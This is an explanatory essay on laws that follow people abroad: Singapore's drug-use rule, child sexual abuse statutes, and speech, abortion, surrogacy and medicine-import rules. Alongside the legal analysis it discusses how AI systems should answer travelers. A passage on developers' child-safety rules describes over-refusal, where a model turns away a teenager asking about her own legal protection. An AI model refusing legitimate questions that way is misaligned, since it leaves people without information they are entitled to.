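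The distinction between possessing and consuming a drug hardly matters to most travelers, since people who use a drug usually possess it first. But it affects whether an answer is correct. Singapore's section 8A covers consumption but not possession, and the Japanese warning did the reverse, so a model that applied one country's rule to the other would be wrong.

### Objections, and what officials reply

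If two colleagues from Singapore share a joint in Vancouver, and one is a permanent resident while the other holds a work pass, only the permanent resident commits an offence under section 8A. Canada would punish neither of them. Coconuts' *Why Singapore made it illegal to take drugs overseas* noted after the Schooling case that the rule surprised some people. That makes the unfairness worse, because people can hardly obey a law they have never heard of.

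Some Singaporeans object to the paternalism more than to the unequal treatment. One woman told the South China Morning Post that Singaporeans were "still being babied" about their choices. K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, answered such criticism by saying that Singapore's policy "doesn't get made in Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok".

That is a fair answer to the claim that Singapore must follow its neighbors. But it does not show that punishing a single use on holiday prevents addiction at home, and the ministry's 2023 reply contains no figures on this. The government could argue that a rule with exceptions for occasional use would deter nobody, because every user would claim to be an occasional one. This seems the better argument for a blanket rule, but it depends on a guess about how people behave.

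Proving when and where a person took a drug is a more technical difficulty, since a urine test detects the drug but does not show where the person took it. In *Public Prosecutor v Norasharee Bin Gous*, officers stopped a man at Woodlands Checkpoint, on the border with Malaysia, on 9 October 2006 and found buprenorphine, an opioid, in his urine. The charge alleged that he had consumed it in Singapore "on or before" that day, so prosecutors evidently do not have to name an exact date.

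Section 8A makes it mostly irrelevant where a citizen or permanent resident took a drug, though the timing can still matter in unusual cases. Someone who became a permanent resident last week might argue that she took the drug before the section covered her, and someone who used etomidate in August 2025 did so before it was a controlled drug. The user would probably have to prove the timing herself because of the presumption in section 22.

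The most troubling objection is that people can consume a drug without knowing it. Anything that contains a controlled drug counts as one, so a cannabis gummy is treated the same way as a joint. The Central Narcotics Bureau's *Commonly Asked Questions* warns that hemp products can contain THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, even when they are labeled as free of it, and that trace amounts are also illegal.

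Vapes carry a similar risk. About one in three vapes that Singapore had recently seized contained etomidate, according to a July 2025 report that Sun and Wong cite. Seized vapes are probably more likely than average to contain the drug, but a tourist who borrows a vape at a party in Malaysia has no way to tell whether it does.

The official replies to this objection have little substance. Asked how a person could prove that someone had spiked his drink, the Bureau says it will follow due process and advises people not to leave drinks unattended. It recommends that travelers worried about edibles check their food and refuse anything from strangers. It also promises to investigate each case thoroughly and act on the facts.

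None of this explains what evidence would be enough to rebut the presumption in section 22. A person who did not know he was taking a drug can try to rebut it, but he has to prove that he didn't know, and his witnesses and receipts may be in another country. The critics have the stronger case on this point, and the Bureau could answer much of it by publishing examples of evidence it has accepted.

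According to the same guidance, drug use that a traveler believes is legal abroad may not be. Smoking cannabis for pleasure in public remained illegal in Thailand, punishable by three months in prison and a fine, even while cannabis shops were common. A Singaporean tourist who smoked outside one could break the law of both countries.

### One traveler's question

A South Korean engineer who is a permanent resident of Singapore is flying to Vancouver for a conference. He asks an AI system, "Edibles are legal in Canada, right? Can I try one?"

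The answer to his first question is yes, for an adult who buys from a legal shop and stays within the limits. A correct answer to the second needs several more facts:

- Singapore treats his use of cannabis in Canada as an offence because he is a permanent resident, and the fact that it is legal in Canada is no defence.
- A gummy counts as a controlled drug, even if it contains very little cannabis.
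- Officers in Singapore may require a urine test when he returns. If both confirmatory tests are positive, he is presumed to have consumed the drug unlawfully, and he may face prison, a fine or rehabilitation.
- South Korea's drug law also applies to him as a citizen, whatever Singapore decides to do.
- He must not take any leftover edibles out of Canada or into Singapore. (Prescribed medicines follow separate rules.)

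The system could not work out most of this from his message, which mentions only Canada. It would need to ask about his citizenship and residence, or explain how the answer depends on them. If he held a Singaporean work pass instead, section 8A would not apply, but he could still lose the pass or be refused entry after a positive test, and South Korean law would still apply.

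## How do laws on child sexual abuse apply to citizens abroad?

The age of consent is the youngest age at which a person can legally agree to sex. Each country sets its own, and visitors must obey it. But many countries also punish their citizens for sexual offences against children abroad, applying their own age limits. Sweden's age of consent is 15, yet a 25-year-old American, Australian or Briton who had sex with a 15-year-old there could go to prison at home.

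Laws that apply to citizens who sexually abuse children abroad are much more common than Singapore's rule on using drugs abroad, partly because two treaties encourage or require them. They differ in their age limits and in how they treat noncitizen residents.

### What the American statute prohibits

The main American law is section 2423 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, and two of its offences matter most to travelers. Subsection (b) makes it a crime for a citizen or permanent resident to travel abroad intending to engage in "illicit sexual conduct", as the statute defines it, even if no such conduct follows. Subsection (c) punishes the conduct itself, whatever the person intended on departure. Each offence carries up to 30 years in prison, and so does an attempt.

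Subsection (b) also applies to people of any nationality who travel into the United States, or between its states, with that intent. Subsection (c) covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it would not apply to a Brazilian engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa, though other American laws might. Prosecutors can charge foreign nationals with trafficking children for sex outside the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On The Extraterritorial Sexual Exploitation*.

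It is no defence that the act was legal where it happened. For example, the Justice Department says an American court could still convict an American who pays a child for sex in a country where prostitution is legal.

Congress has widened the statute several times, usually to close a gap. It created the travel offence in 1994. Prosecutors had trouble proving what travelers had intended, so in 2003 Congress added the offence of conduct abroad. As Pillard and Griffith (2019) explain in *United States v. Joseph Park*, some courts doubted that this offence covered Americans who had settled in another country. Congress extended it to them in 2013 and added the production of child sexual abuse images in 2015. Since December 2023, the travel offence has covered anyone who intended to abuse a child when they traveled, even if that was not the reason for the trip. Congress also added an offence for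 people who commit abuse through their work for an organization, such as an international charity.

### Sixteen or eighteen?

An American who asks which age limit applies abroad needs more than one number, because the statute covers three kinds of conduct:

- For sex without payment, section 2423 borrows the rule that applies in places under direct federal jurisdiction, such as American ships at sea. The U.S. Code sets the limit there at 16, but if the younger person is between 12 and 15, the other must be at least four years older. Sex with a 16- or 17-year-old is still a crime if it involves coercion or a lack of consent.
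- For paid sex, the limit is 18.
- For making sexual images, the limit is also 18.

This statute does not depend on the age of consent in the traveler's home state. A model that applied California's age of consent, 18, to all of a Californian's conduct abroad would be using the wrong law.

Official guidance can also mislead a model. The Justice Department ends its guide by defining a child as anyone under 18 for all the statutes it covers. Taken alone, that definition wrongly suggests that any sexual relationship with a 17-year-old abroad is a federal crime. The department last updated the guide in August 2023, before Congress relettered section 2423, so a model that copied its subsection letters could cite the wrong offence.

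A mistake about age is a limited defence. In a case about paid sex, the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that he reasonably believed the other person was at least 18. The rule on unpaid sex allows a similar defence, with a lower standard of proof, if he reasonably believed the person was at least 16. Marriage was also a defence under that rule until Congress repealed that defence in 2022.

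### Australia and Britain

| | United States | Australia | England and Wales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main law | Section 2423 of Title 18 | Division 272 of the Criminal Code | Section 72 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 |
| General age limit | 16, with a four-year age gap if the younger person is 12 to 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Limit of 18 | Paid sex and sexual images | Adult in a position of trust or authority | Paid sex, sexual images, and adults in a position of trust |
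| Must the act be a crime locally if a citizen does it? | No | No | No |
| And if a resident does it? | No, for permanent residents | No | Yes |

Australia's Parliament enacted Division 272 in 2010. It covers citizens and residents who engage in sexual activity with a child overseas, and those who cause, procure or groom a child to engage in it (Soong, 2026, *What Happens If You Are Charged In Australia*). The maximum penalty for intercourse with a child under 16 is 25 years in prison, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Sexual Intercourse with Child Outside Australia*. A teacher or coach can also commit an offence by engaging in sexual activity with a 16- or 17-year-old in their care. The maximum penalty for that offence is seven years if the activity does not include intercourse, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Sexual Activity Child Outside Australia Position of Authority*.

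Division 272 replaced an Australian law titled "Child Sex Tourism". The Bond Law Review article *Extraterritoriality and the Sexual Conduct of Australians Overseas* points out that the name was too narrow even for that law. Division 272 still applies to an Australian who has lived in Stockholm for ten years, though he is not a tourist.

Under section 72, a British national who does something abroad that would be a listed sexual offence against a child in England and Wales commits that offence even if the act is legal there. A UK resident who is not a British national commits the offence only if the act is also a crime where he did it, a condition known as dual criminality. The court assumes that this condition is met unless the defendant gives notice that he disputes it, in which case the prosecution must prove the foreign law.

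If a British citizen and a Canadian who both live in Leeds each have sex with a 15-year-old in Sweden, only the British citizen commits an offence under section 72. The Canadian may still be liable under Canadian law, which also applies extraterritorially and sets a general age limit of 16. A model told only that the Canadian lives in England could miss both points.

There is a reasonable case for the British distinction. A foreign resident has a weaker tie to Britain than a citizen does, so it is less fair to hold him to British law in a country that permits the act. But the harm to a child is the same whatever the adult's nationality, and Australia and the United States evidently gave that more weight.

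### Young couples

The age limits can also apply to people lawmakers did not have in mind. Suppose an 18-year-old exchange student in Sweden has a 15-year-old girlfriend, and their relationship is lawful there. If he is American, section 2423 does not cover consensual sex between them, because they are less than four years apart. If he is Australian or British, sex with her may be a serious offence under his own country's law.

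Prosecutors in Australia and Britain can decline to bring such a case, and probably would if the relationship were genuine and free of pressure, but the student would depend on their judgment. The American age gap is better for him because he can work out his legal position in advance.

Photographs are a separate risk. If he is American and takes a sexually explicit picture of his girlfriend, the four-year gap does not protect him, and it would make no difference if she were 17. Couples who know the local age of consent may well assume it covers pictures too.

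### The treaties behind these laws

The Optional Protocol on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography, a 2000 United Nations treaty, requires its parties to criminalize the commercial sexual exploitation of children and the production of sexual images of them. Under Article 4, each state "may" prosecute its nationals and habitual residents for these offences abroad, but it is not clearly required to. A UN committee nonetheless criticized the United States in 2008 and 2013 for not covering all the treaty's offences, according to Pillard and Griffith.

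The Lanzarote Convention, a 2007 Council of Europe treaty, is stricter. It requires states to cover offences that their nationals commit abroad. For the main sexual offences, states may not require that the act also be a crime where it was committed (dual criminality) before prosecuting a national. The convention also covers habitual residents, but states may opt out of that provision. Britain's two rules closely match this scheme.

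Neither treaty sets a worldwide age of consent. The Lanzarote Convention leaves each state to choose its own, and it expressly does not aim to regulate consensual sex between minors. Two countries can therefore comply fully and still differ on whether a sexual relationship with a 15-year-old is legal.

### Which power allows Congress to punish abuse abroad?

International law clearly allows a state to punish its own citizens for acts abroad. The American dispute is over whether the US Constitution lets Congress do so, since it gives Congress a list of powers but no general power to punish crime. Courts have upheld section 2423(c) under Congress's powers to regulate commerce with foreign nations and to pass laws that carry out treaties.

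In *United States v. Clark* (McKeown, 2006), the earliest of the main appeal rulings, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the statute as a regulation of foreign commerce. This was also the easiest of those cases because it concerned paid sex with a minor, which is plainly a kind of commerce.

Unpaid abuse is harder to fit under Congress's power to regulate foreign commerce. In *Pendleton* (2011), an American molested a child in Germany six months after arriving. The Third Circuit relied on Congress's power to keep the channels of foreign commerce, which include international travel, free from harmful uses. In *Bollinger* (2015), the Fourth Circuit held that Congress may regulate whatever "demonstrably" affects foreign commerce, a looser test than the substantial effect courts require for domestic commerce. The court reasoned that unpaid abuse could affect prices and other conditions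 in the market for paid abuse, as Hardiman (2025) recounts in *United States of America v. Corrigan Clay*.

In *Park* (2019), a case about abuse and the production of images in Vietnam, the D.C. Circuit relied primarily on the treaty power. The Optional Protocol does not specifically address unpaid abuse, but it sets only minimum requirements, and payment is often so hard to prove that a law limited to paid sex would leave many offenders unpunished. All three judges accepted the treaty argument. Two of them, including Pillard, found that the foreign commerce power also supported the statute, while Griffith saw no need to decide that question.

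In *United States v. Rife* (2022), the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had abused two girls in Cambodia years after moving there. Judges Kethledge and Stranch agreed that the treaty power supported the conviction. But Kethledge, writing for the majority, broke with the other courts by holding that the foreign commerce power did not cover the man's conduct. Bloomberg Law reported that Stranch thought this holding wrong and unnecessary, since it put the court in conflict with three others.

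The Third Circuit considered the question again in *Clay* (2025), a case about an American who abused his adopted daughter while living in Haiti. Judge Hardiman held that either power alone was enough.

The best objection to the commerce argument is that the crime has little to do with the journey. A dissenting judge in *Clark* wrote that the statute punishes conduct whose only link to travel is that it came afterwards. If that is enough, Congress could punish almost any offence by an American who has ever flown abroad. Hardiman replied that Clay had kept close ties to the United States by visiting several times a year, renting out a house there and using a state court to adopt the children. This is a good answer for Clay, but a weaker one for an American who left decades ago and never went back.

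The treaty argument is stronger, at least for now. Even Judge Porter accepted it in *Clay*, though he thought the Third Circuit's view of the commerce power was mistaken. He was bound by *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 ruling in which the Supreme Court let Congress carry out a valid treaty by means that its other powers might not allow. Porter would like the Supreme Court to reconsider *Holland*. The court declined to hear Clay's appeal in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Clay v. United States*, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

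All five courts upheld the statute, so the dispute does not currently help Americans. If the Supreme Court narrowed *Holland*, the ruling would probably affect the Sixth Circuit first. That circuit covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee and has already rejected the other argument.

### How often do prosecutors use these laws?

Recent national totals are hard to find, and appeal rulings are a poor substitute because they include only defendants who challenged the law or their sentence. Sentences in these cases can be long. Clay received 235 months (almost 20 years), and the defendant in *Rife* received 252 months, according to Justia's *United States v. Rife* (2022).

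Prosecutions are probably far fewer than offences, for several reasons. Intent and payment are hard to prove, which is why Congress created an offence that requires neither. Victims and witnesses usually live in another country, so investigators depend on local authorities, who may lack money or training or be corrupt. Children may also wait years before telling anyone, though this delay need not prevent a prosecution under section 2423, because federal law sets no time limit for charging those crimes.

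A conviction abroad does not necessarily prevent prosecution at home either. Pendleton served a prison sentence in Germany, and American prosecutors charged him after he came home. Australia, by contrast, does not allow a second conviction under Division 272 for conduct that a foreign court has already tried.

### What a factual answer should add

People ask about the age of consent in another country for many ordinary reasons. A mother may be sending her 16-year-old on an exchange, or a law student may be comparing statutes. Teenagers ask about their own relationships. An answer that gives only a number is incomplete for nearly all of them, and it is dangerous if an adult takes it as permission.

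For Sweden, a good short answer could read: "The age of consent is 15, but higher limits apply to paid sex, sexual images and some relationships of trust. Visitors' own countries may also punish them for sex with someone under 16 or 18, even if it is legal in Sweden." This is accurate for most travelers and doesn't require asking their nationality. Asking about citizenship would allow a more precise answer, but a worried parent might take the question as an accusation, so it seems better to give the general warning first and then offer details for a particular country.

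The mother mainly needs to know which laws protect her daughter. If an American teacher accompanies the group, American laws on child sexual abuse still apply to him abroad. The daughter should also know that 15 is not the age limit for explicit pictures.

The same laws matter to people who were abused abroad. If a woman asks whether anything can be done about an American who abused her in Haiti when she was 12, a model should tell her that American prosecutors may be able to charge him and explain how to contact them. Referring her only to the Haitian police would be a bad answer.

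### Where developers' rules require refusal

AI developers' child-safety rules prohibit uses that sexualize or exploit children, but they do not forbid discussion of the age of consent. Anthropic's usage policy bans help with grooming, trafficking or any other exploitation of a minor, and defines a minor as anyone under 18 regardless of jurisdiction. OpenAI's usage policies similarly forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualize anyone under 18.

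Because the rules set a fixed limit of 18, they can require a model to refuse even where no law forbids the act. If a 40-year-old man says he wants to sleep with a 16-year-old on his holiday and asks where that would be legal, the model should refuse to help him choose a destination, whatever the local age of consent. It can tell him that his own country's law may apply to him abroad, but it should not work out which acts would escape punishment, because that would help him plan. It should also refuse requests to arrange contact with a minor or to avoid prosecution at home.

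"Which countries have the lowest age of consent?" is harder, because either a researcher or a man planning a trip might ask it. The published rules do not settle whether to answer. Refusing everyone would fail the researcher and achieve little, since encyclopedias print the same list. It seems reasonable to treat the question as one of comparative law, include the warning about home law, and stop if the user connects it to his own sexual plans. Some offenders will hide their purpose, but they will get a list they could have found elsewhere, with a warning that it does not protect them.

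Refusing too readily also harms the people the rules are meant to protect. A 15-year-old on an exchange may ask whether her 24-year-old host is allowed to have sex with her. She needs a plain answer about the law, without sexual detail, and a way to reach someone she can trust. If the model refuses because her message mentions a minor and sex, she may have to rely only on what the host tells her about the law.

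## Do laws on speech, abortion and surrogacy follow people across borders?

Some do, but they cover different people. Thailand's ban on insulting the king and Hong Kong's National Security Law apply to anyone, anywhere. Italy's ban on surrogacy abroad applies to Italian citizens. In American abortion disputes, states have mostly threatened people who help a patient travel or send her pills, rather than the patient herself.

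Countries broadly agree that child sexual abuse should be a crime, and treaties support prosecuting it across borders. They agree much less about speech, abortion and surrogacy. One state may punish what another protects as a right, and the state that protects it will rarely help the other make an arrest. The punishing state therefore tends to enforce its law only once the person arrives there.

### Arrested on arrival for an old post

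Saad Almadi, a dual Saudi-American citizen, posted 14 tweets critical of the Saudi government over seven years. The tweets mentioned corruption and the killing of the dissident writer Jamal Khashoggi. Almadi was in the United States when he posted them, according to the Middle East Democracy Center's *Saudi Authorities Should Quash New Sentence Against U.S. Citizen Saad Almadi*.

In November 2021 Almadi flew to Riyadh to visit his family, and the authorities arrested him after he landed. A court sentenced him to 16 years in prison under counter-terrorism and cybercrime laws, and an appeal court raised this to 19, according to MENA Rights Group's *Saudi-American citizen sentenced again to 3 years in prison*. He left prison in March 2023 but could not leave the country. In September 2025 a court gave him a three-year travel ban and a new three-year prison sentence, which it would not enforce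 because of his age. Saudi Arabia lifted the ban that November, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudis lift travel ban on US citizen sentenced for tweets* (2025).

The tweets were lawful when and where he wrote them, but that did not protect him in Riyadh. A post can stay online for years, and people in the country it criticizes can read it, so the government there can claim that the offence happened partly on its territory.

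Thailand can also prosecute foreigners for what they said at home. Section 112 of its Criminal Code punishes insulting the king, the queen, the heir or the regent with 3 to 15 years in prison. Section 7 extends this and other offences against the security of the kingdom to acts committed abroad by people of any nationality. In 2011 Thai police arrested Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American visiting from Colorado, who had posted translated passages of a banned biography of the king. He pleaded guilty, was sentenced to two and a half years, and left prison in 2012 after a royal pardon. The same sections would also cover a Dutch tourist who had mocked the king while at home in Utrecht, although her risk may be much smaller.

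### Hong Kong's Article 38

Article 38 of Hong Kong's National Security Law applies to people who are not permanent residents of the city and commit the law's offences against it from elsewhere (Elegant, 2020). Article 37 covers permanent residents who are abroad. Together, the two articles cover anyone abroad who commits one of these offences against Hong Kong, even someone with no other tie to the city. Cora Chan, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Elegant that the scope exceeded "the wildest of expectations".

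Mika Yuen Ching-ting's conviction, which people often mention alongside Article 38, was under a different law. Yuen, a 23-year-old from Hong Kong, was studying in Japan. Police arrested her in March 2023 when she came home to renew her identity card, according to NDTV. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong student who made seditious online posts in Japan jailed* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to publishing seditious posts and that a magistrate sentenced her to two months in jail.

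The court convicted her under a colonial-era sedition law. She had published only two of the 13 posts while in Hong Kong, and the South China Morning Post reported doubts about whether that law covered acts overseas. Because she pleaded guilty, prosecutors did not have to establish at trial that it did. Hong Kong replaced the law in March 2024 with an ordinance that has its own sedition offence, according to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025). A model would therefore be wrong to cite her case as an example of Article 38 or to describe the colonial law as still in force.

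Hong Kong police have, however, tried to enforce Article 38. They have offered rewards of HK$1 million for help in arresting activists who live abroad and are wanted for alleged national security offences. One of the activists is a US citizen.

The best argument for laws like this is that a state must be able to defend itself against people who attack it from outside. China Daily defended Article 38 on this ground and compared it with section 5 of the German Criminal Code, which covers treason committed abroad. The argument is convincing for someone who plans a coup from a neighboring country, but much less so for a student who posts a slogan, because a slogan does not threaten a state the way treason does.

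There is also a practical objection. If every state punished speech made abroad like this, people who post online would have to obey the strictest speech law of any country they might ever visit. They can't do that, because they don't know where they will travel in ten years or what will be illegal there by then. For ordinary political speech, the case against punishing what people say abroad seems clearly stronger than the case for it.

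### Alabama's threat against people who help travelers

Each American state makes most of its own criminal law, so a state line can matter as much as a national border. In *Dobbs* (2022) the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and Alabama's near-total ban took effect. Anyone who performs an abortion there faces 10 to 99 years in prison, except in a medical emergency, but the woman who has the abortion is exempt.

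After *Dobbs*, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, said he could prosecute people who helped women get abortions in other states, mainly under conspiracy law. An 1896 Alabama statute punishes agreements made in the state to do something elsewhere that would be a crime in Alabama, even if it is legal where it happens. Whether the statute applies depends on where people make the agreement, not on their citizenship or residence.

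The threat alone stopped people from helping. Four parties who later sued were receiving as many as 95 inquiries a week about abortions elsewhere, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Yellowhammer Fund v. Attorney General of Alabama Steve Marshall* (2025). The clinics and the doctor among them stopped answering such questions and stopped sending medical records to doctors in other states. The Yellowhammer Fund, a charity that had paid for abortions and booked bus and plane tickets, suspended its abortion fund for nearly three years, according to *Protecting the right to help Alabamians access legal abortion care*, by its lawyers at the Lawyering Project.

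On 31 March 2025 Judge Myron Thompson ruled against Marshall. Marshall had argued that the Constitution's clause on the privileges of citizens stops a state from treating visitors worse than residents but doesn't limit the state they came from. Thompson held that the constitutional right to travel between states also includes doing what is lawful at the destination. He relied partly on a 1975 opinion in which the Supreme Court said Virginia could not prosecute its residents for going to New York for an abortion. He also cited Justice Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in *Dobbs* but wrote separately that a state may not bar a resident from traveling to another state for an abortion.

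Thompson's reading fits a federation of equal states better than the opposing view, though that view has a respectable precedent. In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the Supreme Court let Florida punish one of its citizens for the way he gathered sponges at sea, even if he was outside the state's waters. By the same reasoning, Alabama could perhaps govern its citizens in Illinois. But no other state makes the law for the high seas, whereas Illinois has its own abortion law, which permits what Alabama forbids.

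*Judgment* (Thompson, 2025), the order that accompanied the opinion, declares that such prosecutions would violate both the right to travel and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Thompson did not issue an injunction, a direct order to Marshall, but he kept the power to issue one later. Marshall did not appeal, so the judgment is final, though it does not bind courts in other states.

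### Idaho's law on helping minors

Idaho's law is narrower than Alabama's threat but harder to dismiss. Section 18-623 of the Idaho Code, enacted in 2023, makes it a crime for an adult to procure an abortion for a minor, or get her abortion pills, by "recruiting, harboring or transporting" her within Idaho with the intent to hide the abortion from her parents or guardian. The penalty is two to five years in prison, according to Legal Voice's *Matsumoto v. Labrador*, an account by lawyers challenging the law.

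The law applies to anyone who does this in Idaho, regardless of where they live or where the abortion takes place. A 19-year-old from Oregon who arranges an abortion there for a 16-year-old friend in Boise, and drives her to it without her parents' knowledge, could be guilty in Idaho even though the abortion is legal in Oregon. The girl's mother could lawfully make the same drive.

Idaho argued in *Attorney General Labrador's Motion for Certification to the Idaho Supreme Court* (April 2026) that the crime is interference with parents, which happens in Idaho whatever happens afterwards. It argued that a state can punish someone for enticing a child away, wherever they take the child. It also argued that minors have no right to travel without their parents' consent, so strangers have no right to take them.

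The filing also relies on *Jones v. Helms* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let Georgia punish child abandonment more severely if the parent then left the state. This comparison is weaker than the argument about parents, because the Georgia parent had committed a crime before leaving, whereas driving a friend to Oregon is normally innocent. In the Boise example, the drive becomes criminal only because of the secrecy and the abortion, which Oregon permits.

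Legal Voice objects that some girls would face violence if their parents knew, and that others are pregnant because a parent abused them. Idaho's argument from parental rights is weakest in those cases and considerably stronger where the parents are merely likely to disagree.

A federal judge blocked the whole law in November 2023. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed enforcement of the harboring and transporting provisions while the case continued, which the Idaho Attorney General celebrated in *Attorney General Labrador Successfully Defends Idaho's Abortion Trafficking Laws at Ninth Circuit*. Since March 2025 an injunction has stopped the attorney general from enforcing the recruiting provision, but not the rest of the law. Those orders were based on free speech and whether the law was too vague, so they did not settle the claim about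 the right to travel.

In April 2026 both sides asked for judgment without a trial. The attorney general also proposed asking the Idaho Supreme Court, which has never interpreted the law, what "recruiting" means. The case could still end without a ruling on travel, because he argues that the plaintiffs have no standing to sue. One of them, a lawyer, testified that she could not recall working with a pregnant minor. An abortion fund could identify only one Idaho minor it had transported, in 2020, before the law existed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Matsumoto v. Labrador* lists the case as ongoing, with the docket last updated in late July 2026.

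Idaho's abortion law, which leads some patients to seek care in other states, is changing too. In August 2026 another federal judge barred the state from prosecuting doctors for abortions that protect a patient's health, including her mental health, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A federal judge blocks Idaho from prosecuting doctors for health-protecting abortions* (2026). Doctors had been sending some of these patients to Utah. The state appealed, and the Lawyering Project's *Seyb v. Members of the Idaho Board of Medicine* reports that a divided appeal panel has suspended the ruling. The date it gives for that order is doubtful, so doctors and patients should check the court record before relying on either decision. Idaho voters are also due to decide on an abortion measure this fall.

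### What shield laws protect

Many states where abortion is legal have passed shield laws, which stop their officials from helping another state investigate or punish care that was lawful where the doctor provided it. Some, including New York's, also protect doctors who prescribe abortion pills online to patients in states with bans.

In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted a New York doctor, Margaret Carpenter, on a charge of this kind, and New York's governor refused to extradite her. The Constitution requires states to surrender people who flee from justice, but a doctor who was in New York the whole time has not fled Louisiana.

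Both states can claim territorial jurisdiction. Louisiana can argue that the pills arrived and took effect there, and New York can argue that the doctor practiced medicine there under a New York license. The *Lotus* case raised roughly the same problem, since an act on one ship caused harm on another.

A shield law binds only the state that passed it. Louisiana police could arrest Carpenter if she changed planes in New Orleans, and if she traveled to a third state, that state might hand her over to Louisiana. A shield law also doesn't protect patients once they go home, so a woman who returns to Alabama from Illinois depends on the exemption in Alabama's own ban and on her constitutional right to travel.

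### Italy's ban on surrogacy abroad

In surrogacy, a woman carries a pregnancy for someone else who intends to raise the child. Italy banned surrogacy within its borders in 2004. A law that took effect on 3 December 2024 extended the ban to Italian citizens who use surrogacy abroad, even in a country where it is legal and even if the surrogate is unpaid. The penalty is three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million.

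Supporters of Italy's surrogacy law used the phrase "universal crime", which could easily mislead a model. Unlike the rule on piracy, the law depends on nationality. It does not cover a French couple who hire a surrogate in California, or the Californian surrogate.

Italy's extension of its surrogacy ban to citizens abroad covers some people with hardly any tie to the country. The text makes no exception for a woman in Buenos Aires who holds Italian citizenship through a great-grandfather and has never been to Italy. A Frenchman who has lived in Milan for twenty years is outside the extension because he isn't Italian, but if he signs the contract or organizes the arrangement from Milan, prosecutors could argue that he committed part of the offence in Italy.

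The strongest argument for the law is that rich people can easily avoid a ban limited to Italy. Italy's Constitutional Court has described surrogacy as an intolerable offence to women's dignity, and someone who accepts that view has little reason to care which country the woman lives in. But many countries do not accept it, including some that regulate surrogacy carefully and regard the surrogate as a capable adult making a choice. No treaty requires Italy to override those countries' judgment, as treaties do for child abuse.

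A more serious objection is that the law could harm children. In Italy, an intended parent who has no genetic link to the child generally has to adopt to become a legal parent, and the application would give the authorities evidence of the surrogacy. For fear of punishment, a father might therefore avoid adoption, even though it would protect his child if the other parent died.

The text of Italy's surrogacy law does not show how likely a prosecution is. There were bound to be few cases at first, because the law cannot apply to acts completed before December 2024, and a pregnancy arranged after that date would normally end in late 2025 at the earliest. Italian judges can also refer the law to the Constitutional Court, which may strike it down or narrow it. When a couple asks about prosecutions, an AI system should search for current information and distinguish complaints and investigations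 from convictions.

### A law, a threat and a conviction

A law's reach is the set of people and acts its text covers, while its enforcement record is what officials have done with it. The two can differ greatly, and there are several stages between them.

| Law | Whom it covers | A known step in its enforcement or review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thailand's royal-insult law | Anyone, anywhere | Conviction of a visiting American in 2011 |
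| Hong Kong's National Security Law | Anyone, anywhere | Rewards for the arrest of activists abroad |
| Hong Kong's colonial sedition law (replaced in 2024) | Disputed for acts overseas | Conviction in 2023, on a guilty plea |
| Alabama's conspiracy law, applied to abortion travel | Anyone who makes the agreement in Alabama | Threat to prosecute, which a court declared unconstitutional in 2025 |
| Idaho's law on helping minors | Adults who act in Idaho | Partly blocked since March 2025 |
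| Italy's surrogacy law | Italian citizens abroad | In force since December 2024 |

If a model tells a volunteer in Alabama that helping a woman get an abortion in Illinois is a crime, it presents the attorney general's threat as law. It would also prolong the threat's effect after a court rejected it in March 2025. Before then, though, leaving out the threat would have been just as bad, because the volunteer needed to know that the attorney general might prosecute her.

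The opposite mistake is to treat the absence of a known conviction as permission, since the person most at risk may be the first one prosecuted. Harm can also begin before a conviction and continue after a prison term. Almadi could not leave Saudi Arabia for more than two and a half years after his release from prison.

Suppose someone in Mobile, Alabama, asks, "Can I get in trouble for driving my sister to Illinois for an abortion?" If the sister is an adult, a good answer would say that Alabama's attorney general threatened to prosecute people who help with such trips, but a federal court declared such prosecutions unconstitutional in 2025 and he did not appeal. It would also say that Alabama's abortion ban exempts the patient. If the sister is 16 and the drive starts in Boise, Idaho, the answer depends on whether their parents know about the abortion.

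## What decides whether a traveler may carry a medicine across a border?

The country a traveler is entering decides whether she may bring in a medicine. Officials there usually want to know its active ingredient, the amount she is carrying, what papers she has and whether she asked for permission in advance. Her prescription is often one of those papers, but it rarely settles the question, because it authorizes a pharmacist at home to supply the medicine and doesn't authorize her to import it into another country, such as Japan.

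Each country applies its own rules to medicines entering its territory, so a traveler carrying one medicine may have to comply with the rules of three or four countries on a single trip. Unlike Italy's ban on surrogacy, these rules seldom apply to what people do abroad. A traveler who breaks a country's rules may face delay, confiscation, refusal of entry or arrest, according to the US CDC's *Traveling with Prohibited or Restricted Medications*. *Traveling with Medication*, security advice from OSAC, a State Department body, warns that the traveler may even be charged with drug trafficking, with no recourse from the US government.

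### What the drug conventions offer travelers

Two United Nations treaties underlie most national rules. The Single Convention of 1961 covers narcotic drugs, including morphine, oxycodone and cannabis, and aims mainly to limit them to medical and scientific use. The 1971 Convention covers psychotropic substances such as amphetamine, methylphenidate and diazepam (Valium).

Only the 1971 treaty has a rule about travelers' own medicines. According to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Provisions regarding travellers under treatment involving the use of medical preparations*, Article 4 of the treaty lets states allow international travelers to carry small quantities of lawfully obtained medicines for personal use. The rule excludes substances in Schedule I, the treaty's most restricted list.

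Article 4 allows states to make this exception but does not require it, and both treaties let states adopt stricter controls. Japan therefore would not break either treaty by refusing a medicine that an American doctor prescribed.

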